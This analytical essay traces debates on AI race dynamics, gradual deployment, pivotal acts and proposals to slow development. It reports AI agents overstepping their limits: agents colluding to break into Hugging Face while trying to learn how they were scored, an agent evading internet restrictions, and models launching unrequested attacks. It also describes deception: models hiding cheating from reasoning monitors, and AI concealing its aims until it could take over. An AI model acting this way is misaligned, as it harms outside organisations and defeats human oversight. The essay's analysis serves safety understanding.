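A company that takes its time may lose customers to one that does not. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, treated this as a collective action problem, much like the one companies face when they share groundwater. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust in the other companies, a large shared benefit from caution, a small loss from being cautious alone, a small gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a large shared loss if nobody is cautious.

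The five factors fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is then the better choice if

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (racing alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race),

where each bracket stands for what the company gets in that case. Suppose the company gets 10 if both are careful, −4 if it is careful alone, 8 if it races alone and 2 if both race. It should be careful only if *p* is above 75%. Now suppose an accident convinces the company that a race would end badly for everyone, so that its value falls from 2 to −3. A *p* of just over 33% is then enough. A visible failure can therefore make cooperation easier even before anybody knows how to fix the fault.

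The result changes if racing alone could bring a decisive strategic advantage. If that advantage is worth 100 to the company, no amount of trust makes caution the better choice, because a trusting rival is the easiest to beat. Shah similarly thought racing wasn't worth it for anyone, since it brought a little more power at a higher risk of extinction, but said he would worry more if a small lead could be decisive. The hope for cooperation therefore depends on the claim that no project can pull far ahead.

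### Deployment as a way to learn

OpenAI later built its public strategy around gradual change. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought AGI would be safest if it came soon but takeoff was slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning. If AI research stops while chips keep improving, someone can later put all the unused computing power (a "compute overhang") into one training run and cause a jump. Using that power as it becomes available keeps progress smoother. If a company holds a model back, a rival may release something like it later, and society then faces a larger step all at once. The leading companies at the time were also few and all Western, so they might find it easier to coordinate than whoever came later.

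Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also suggested that the world could agree to limit how fast the best AI improves each year. A critic of the strategy replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can make AGI arrive sooner more easily than it can slow what follows. Another reader predicted that outsiders would suspect motivated reasoning, since the strategy recommends what an AI company would probably want to do anyway.

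The argument for learning from use is stronger than the argument for haste. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to encounter failures in real conditions before they can become reliable. This takes time because people do not like being test subjects. But an AI that does research inside its own company needs no customers, so its abilities can grow without this delay.

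In *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra hoped that a company that found a dangerous ability in an AI system before releasing it would already have a written plan for responding, including how far to improve its security and whom in government to tell. She also hoped the company would share what it had learned with other developers. Introducing a later interview with Cotra, Robert Wiblin noted that companies planned to move AI labour to safety work when AI began to improve itself rapidly, but that none had committed to a particular proportion. The pressure to compete at that moment might be too strong to resist.

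### The gap between testing and use

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the fullest case against learning by trial and error in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that developers can survive their mistakes only until a system is able to take over the world. All testing has to happen before that point, but the methods tested must still work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compared this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach once it has left.

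On this view, smooth progress does not help much. The first system able to take over may be only slightly more capable than the one before, but it is the first that would succeed if it tried. Until then, a system with harmful aims would behave well in every test, like the deceptive AI in Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, so developers could not tell its aims from those tests. In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that developers would see a weaker system avoid things people disapprove of, and would congratulate themselves on how good it was.

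In his 2019 interview, Shah had agreed that a catastrophe would almost certainly involve deception, but said he would be very surprised if no AI had been caught deceiving people before then. A system that hides information will sometimes do it clumsily, and people will want to know why the system left it out. Weaker systems should also misjudge their chances of success. If 300 AI systems would each turn on their developers, and each had an independent 1% chance of trying too early, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. Having many developers is therefore an advantage, as long as their systems differ enough to make different mistakes.

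But training may then remove the warning signs without removing all of the harmful aims. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have harmful aims, and a test exposes 15 of them. If the developers discard those 15, 5 of the remaining 85 systems are harmful, or about 6%. If they instead train the 15 until they pass, they might correct 5 and teach the other 10 to hide their aims. All 100 systems would then pass the test, but 15 would still be harmful.

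Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed a mild version of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but often no longer wrote down its intention. Nothing suggests that this model was planning a takeover, but the experiment shows that a fix can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault itself, which is the superficial patching that MIRI expected.

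Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training and by looking for causes inside the model. Neither measure fully answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because no test can safely give an AI a real chance to take over. Their objection shows that past success cannot prove the critical system safe, but it does not show that the system will have harmful aims. Shah still sees no compelling argument that it will by default. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected that the kinds of alignment methods AI companies already use would prevent catastrophic misalignment.

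### The agent incidents of 2026

A real case relevant to this argument occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosted much of the world's open AI software. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

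The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July, nine days after it began, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. That is quick for a thorough investigation, and the reports gave every other developer an account of the failure.

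Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the first of these tests to April, so the public learned of some of the breaches more than three months late. Hugging Face had made its own disclosure two weeks before Anthropic's. That may have led Anthropic to check its records, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

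These were partial failures of the sort that Shah and Gleave had expected. They were visible and killed nobody, and developers learned from them that many copies of an AI may work together even when their developers assume they can't. The agents sought a better understanding of their score, which is closer to Christiano's worry about AI that pursues whatever people measure than to the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A supporter of the first-try argument can also say that agents able to avoid detection would not appear in any report. Both sides expected something like these incidents, so the incidents provide little evidence for one side over the other.

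The incidents also happened during tests and training, before any public release, so staged release would not have prevented them. If agents can do harm while their developers are still examining them, a company needs to contain a system before it knows what the system can do.

The problem has proved harder to fix than to detect. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI had identified its agents in the July attack two months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September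 2026) reports that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference may come from skill, since a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail, but greater skill also makes misbehavior more serious.

### Pauses and proposals to slow down

The companies did stop some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing Astra six days later. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

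OpenAI went further in September, pausing all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India links the pause to the agent that got around its internet limits, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), links it to incidents over the summer.

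OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best example so far of the gradualist argument holding in practice. A developer looked for a known kind of failure, found it in a stronger system, and gave up a valuable release.

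These pauses also count against the prediction that companies will always patch and redeploy, at least when the failures are public and embarrassing. The companies' written commitments had made pauses seem less likely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Each of these pauses was short or has no announced end, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

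On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more collective approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would do the same.

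Askell and colleagues' reasoning supports starting with evaluators, because a company that admits them loses little if its rivals do not follow, and evaluators who can see inside several companies give each of them reason to trust the others. They could also carry lessons between developers faster than public reports do. A company that slows down alone loses much more. Mark Zuckerberg suggested three days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On 29 September Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech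 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and no agreement yet limits how fast any of the companies may develop it.

Whether a general slowdown would help also depends on when people learn the most. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a six-month pause would lose about three months later on, because chips would keep improving and progress would be faster when it resumed. Another thought a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it for alignment research. Together, these guesses imply that an early pause loses five times as much useful time as it gains. But developers now have agents that escape their limits and cooperate without permission, and they do not yet know how to prevent this reliably. A pause in 2026 would give them time to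 study these failures, so the months gained might be as useful as those lost later.

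## How far opinion moved, and why

The work of 2018 to 2020 gave researchers reasons to abandon the plan for a decisive project, but there is little direct evidence on whether many of them did so, or did so for those reasons. Nobody seems to have polled the field on whether one careful project should get ahead and stop the rest. The available evidence is mostly people's remarks about their own views and their colleagues', along with one survey about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

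### What people reported

Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute argued for "measured skepticism" in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a conference in London. He accepted that AI might change the world as much as farming or industry had, but asked whether that should influence what people do today.

The following May, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Adamczewski read the book as relying on a sudden jump in capability for three claims: that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that learning by trial and error would be impossible, and that a "treacherous turn" was likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. Newer arguments did not need the jump. Christiano and Grace still saw misaligned AI as the source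 of danger, while others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. Adamczewski added that the newer arguments had been worked out in less detail, and that it was often unclear which ones motivated people in the field. He compared published arguments and did not count how many people believed them.

The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments, but that he had "no conception" of how common each view was.

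Some readers of Christiano's essay on takeoff described changing their minds. One moved towards continuous takeoff mainly because they realised how little natural selection had favoured general intelligence in chimpanzees. Another moved strongly in the same direction "from a position of ignorance". But a third already knew Christiano's view and had expected a better defence of it, so he took the essay as evidence against it and moved the other way. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments. The essay changed some minds, but these readers chose to comment, so we can't infer from them how many. They were also writing about takeoff, and someone can accept a gradual takeoff and still want a careful project to lead.

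The most direct testimony about the essay's effect comes from Garfinkel, who said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he thought it had been "pretty influential in shifting views within the community".

Much of the older thinking survived in OpenAI's charter, published two months after the essay. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI no longer claimed that it had to win, but it still planned for a point when all careful developers should unite behind one leading project.

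### The survey of 2020

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett collected the best available numbers. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and other organisations, and 75 replied. They published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

Clarke and his colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. One, labelled "Superintelligence", was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The others were Christiano's two kinds of failure, a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios". The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named causes and 20% for "other scenarios".

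The typical respondent therefore considered the classic story of a sudden takeover no more likely than several alternatives. But opinions differed widely. A quarter of respondents gave the classic story a probability of 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Every cause on the list got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Few respondents were sure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

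The survey also has the only figure on how views had changed. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues warned against treating this as strong evidence that belief in fast takeoff had collapsed, because respondents might have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher gives a 6% chance to a takeover by a single AI and a 4% chance to all other AI catastrophes. The single AI accounts for 60% of the danger. She then reads about war, misuse and influence-seeking systems, and raises her estimate for the other catastrophes to 24%. The single AI's share falls to 20%, even though she thinks such a takeover is as likely as before. Something like this probably did happen, because almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in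 the four years or so before the survey.

The 60 researchers who did not reply also make the result uncertain. If all 75 respondents answered this question, about 52 had lowered their estimates. That would be 39% of the original 135 if no nonrespondents had done the same, and 83% if all of them had. The answers also rely on respondents' memories of their earlier beliefs. The survey is good evidence that the sudden takeover scenario no longer stood out in the field by 2020, but it is much weaker evidence about takeoff speed, and it did not cover support for a decisive project.

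### A new view or less confidence in the old one

In 2020, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum argued in reply to MacAskill that researchers had not changed their basic assumptions. Christiano and Yudkowsky still agreed about what a superhuman AI would do, and differed mainly about the years before it. According to the writer, researchers had only become less confident of a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

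Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what rivals would have when the leading AI project reached the critical level of capability. This mattered for planning because whether a project can be decisive depends on the answer. A sudden jump in capability was the main reason to expect a single winner, so people who lost confidence in the jump had much less reason to expect that outcome.

However, people who come to think a sudden jump is less likely may still support the plan. A reader of Adamczewski's summary thought that many people who prepared for a sudden jump had never considered it likely, and prepared because the consequences would be so bad. Suppose a safety plan works only after a sudden jump, and a researcher lowers her estimate of the chance of a jump from 40% to 20%. The plan is now worth half as much to her, but that may still be more than anything else she could work on.

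Some people did not change their views. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander described Yudkowsky as still expecting a sudden jump.

### Did the new view of takeoff cause the change?

Alexander wrote that in a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls what happens and can act without lobbying governments. The slower the takeoff, the more people should work on steering governments and companies. Anyone who was persuaded by Christiano's case for slow takeoff therefore had a reason to lose interest in a decisive project.

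But Garfinkel also saw no clear reason why Christiano's essay couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s. Hanson had made related arguments in 2008, and they had not changed the field's main plan. If similar reasoning persuaded many more people ten years later, the quality of the essay may be only part of the explanation, since both the audience and AI had changed by then.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, attribute much of the change to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples. The computing power behind the leading AI systems had doubled roughly every two years until about 2012, then began doubling every few months. Burden and colleagues also cite Ngo's point that if computing power is the main driver of AI progress, progress should be fairly continuous, because the supply of computing power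 grows that way. Deep learning also made it less natural to expect a lone winner, since DeepMind, OpenAI and others were openly using similar methods and had the money to keep up with one another.

Yudkowsky had already revised his account by 2017, before Christiano's essay. He wrote that he would no longer focus on a "seed AI" that rewrites itself, and would talk more generally about how quickly a system gains capability. He cited the rapid improvement of Go programs, which had not needed to rewrite themselves. He saw deep learning as a new example of how suddenly AI can improve, though not everyone drew the same conclusion from it.

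New people also entered the field. Burden and colleagues write that the publicity around *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning attracted researchers and money, and that the growth of AI governance brought in social and political scientists. One of Adamczewski's readers remarked that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main danger, but that they were not yet considered part of the field.

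Newcomers can greatly change a field's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. If 16 of a field's 20 members favour a decisive project, and 80 newcomers arrive, of whom 16 favour it, support falls from 80% to 32%. But newcomers cannot explain the whole shift, because 69% of the survey's respondents reported that their own estimates had changed.

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo also considered whether the apparent shift was only a change of emphasis, because readers had misunderstood the original arguments or their supporters had stressed some beliefs at the expense of others. Bostrom is a good example, since he gave a whole chapter to worlds with many powerful AIs. Ngo said he would be surprised if any one explanation accounted for most of the change.

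### Critch's criticism of pivotal acts

In 2022 Critch raised a different objection, that a decisive project would be wrong or self-defeating even if it could succeed. He was responding to groups that hoped to use safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by hacking rivals or destroying their hardware. Critch argued that such a group would need staff who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions would struggle to trust the group, and its members would struggle to trust one another as it grew.

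Critch also rejected the claim that only the project could act. He argued that if its AI was powerful enough to stop everyone else, it could also produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Governments and other institutions could then choose a remedy and carry it out with far more legitimacy than a private laboratory.

In June of that year Yudkowsky restated the opposite view. He argued that while only one or a few groups have AGI, someone has to use it to prevent the others from building an unsafe one, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to do this. His usual example of a sufficient act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He also had little faith in governments, as his remarks about Covid had shown.

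Critch's first point holds at any takeoff speed, since a plan to sabotage competitors will alarm them regardless. His second point depends on how governments respond to evidence. The agent attacks of 2026 were a modest test of this, and three months later no government had set a binding limit on the pace of AI development. But a demonstration of an AI that could shut down every rival would be far more alarming.

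MIRI's later history suggests that a group can give up on a decisive project without accepting Christiano's view of takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that AI must still be safe at the first critical try, so they had not become gradualists. But MIRI has moved away from its 2017 plan, which relied on a careful project finishing first. *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) compares MIRI's current proposal to a ban on all AI research that needs large amounts of computing power.

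### A national project

The idea of a single leading project soon returned, with governments in the central role. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an American-led effort to build superintelligence before China could. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* noted in December that most American politicians still preferred to keep a general lead in technology rather than race specifically for superintelligence.

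These proposals revived the premise that the first developer can outclass everyone else, but changed the danger that this lead was meant to prevent. MIRI had feared unsafe AI from any developer, friendly or hostile. Aschenbrenner also wanted to stop an authoritarian state from using a perfectly obedient AI to dominate the world. Making AI safe would not remove that danger, and an enemy with a well-controlled superintelligence might be the worst case.

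A national project could give a government the same advantage with millions of copies of a model, or with many specialised systems, as with a single general agent, as long as rivals had nothing comparable.

In reply, Katzke and Futerman accepted the assumptions of those who favored a race and examined what followed from them. They argued that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities rose extremely fast, because with slower progress other states would build their own systems and keep up. The superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost decisively.

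If all this is true, a rival nuclear power has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, and the project would be too large to hide. China might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman thought this risk was highest, at least in theory, when capabilities rose fastest. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power at home to end the democracy they had set out to protect.

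These dangers change the reasoning about cooperation. In the example based on Askell and colleagues' five factors, a prize worth 100 to a company made caution pointless, however much it trusted its rival. Suppose a state that races alone has a 70% chance of getting past each of the three dangers (war, loss of control and tyranny), and so a 34% chance of getting past them all. If victory is worth 100 and failure −100, racing alone is worth 34 − 66, or about −32. Mutual restraint is then much better, even for a state that is sure to finish first.

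Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because every state prefers mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the others did. The remedy for a trust dilemma is a way to verify that nobody is cheating.

The result depends on how large the dangers are. If the state has a 90% chance of getting past each one, it has a 73% chance of getting past all three, and racing alone is worth about 46. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government that trusts its engineers and its constitution could accept their reasoning and still race. They also expected inspectors to easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is now doubtful because companies use the same general models to serve customers and to do AI research.

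In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered the narrower question of whether the West should merge its AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it could intensify the race with China, and its effect on security was unclear. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought the strength that Aschenbrenner valued in a leading project was a reason to keep several projects that could check one another.

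A year later, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed a joint project for countries caught between the United States and China, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would pool their resources to protect their sovereignty and gain more influence over the rules for AI. The project would be large and centralised, but it would add a competitor at the frontier rather than try to end the competition.

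### AI 2040

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a small lead could be decisive, but he now recommends that nobody be allowed to have one. In July 2026 his research group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

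Even if Kokotajlo now counts as a gradualist, his views are not reassuring. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He told Lawfare in August that he worried most about loss of control, and then about concentration of power. Even if a company's AI obeyed it perfectly, he said, letting the AI improve itself at full speed would be a "power grab", because the company's chief executive might end up able to control the government.

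Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions and make developers publish how they train their models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that several companies in several countries should reach comparable capabilities. This reverses the strategy of secrecy that Kokotajlo described in 2019, because the leading developer could no longer keep its training methods to itself.

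The plan also tries to make the slowdown reversible. A compute overhang would build up during the delay, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The group therefore wants each side to be able to destroy computing capacity the other has built since the deal.

Compared with MIRI's plan of 2017, the recent proposals change the conclusion more than the belief in a powerful leader:

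| Proposal | Can the first project outclass the rest? | Main danger | Who should lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | Yes | Unsafe AI from any other project | One careful project |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, in military power | A hostile state with superintelligence | The United States and its allies |
| Katzke and Futerman, 2024 | Yes, for the sake of argument | War, loss of control and tyranny | Nobody |
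| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Yes, unless governments prevent it | Loss of control, then concentrated power | Nobody, with several companies level |

Plan A also keeps part of the premise that AI must be safe on the first try. Kokotajlo shared Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an AI that hides its aims during testing, but he thought that with enough time developers could stop, start again with a different design and get help from AI researchers they had reason to trust. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group called the plan "extremely iterative", because companies would have time to gather evidence and governments would have time to respond. Plan A would use an agreement to bring about the slow, open development that the optimists of 2019 had expected to happen anyway.

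Someone still has to stop everyone else from building superintelligence, and Plan A gives this job to governments. Each would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. Kokotajlo's group estimated that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. The group gave the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it did happen.

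Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after Plan A came out, 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition. That falls well short of accepting Plan A, which would require these companies to give away their most valuable secrets.

A METR staff member made this objection in *Total research transparency would be nice*, adding that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The writer expected the world to settle for something more limited, with outside auditors inspecting each company. Kokotajlo's partial answer is that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. He now regrets that the scenario has little serious regulation before the deal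 with China, and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

Openness also helps anyone who breaks the agreement. "AI 2040 transparency plan" acknowledges that publishing all research would give up the secrecy of algorithms, and lists alternatives such as publishing only part of it. Kokotajlo replies that a hidden project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, because even a project with all of the remaining 1% of computing power would have about a hundredth of their combined total. But under Plan A, the open projects pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and may stay paused until alignment is solved. A hidden project could start from everything they had published and overtake them during the pause, even if it advanced slowly.
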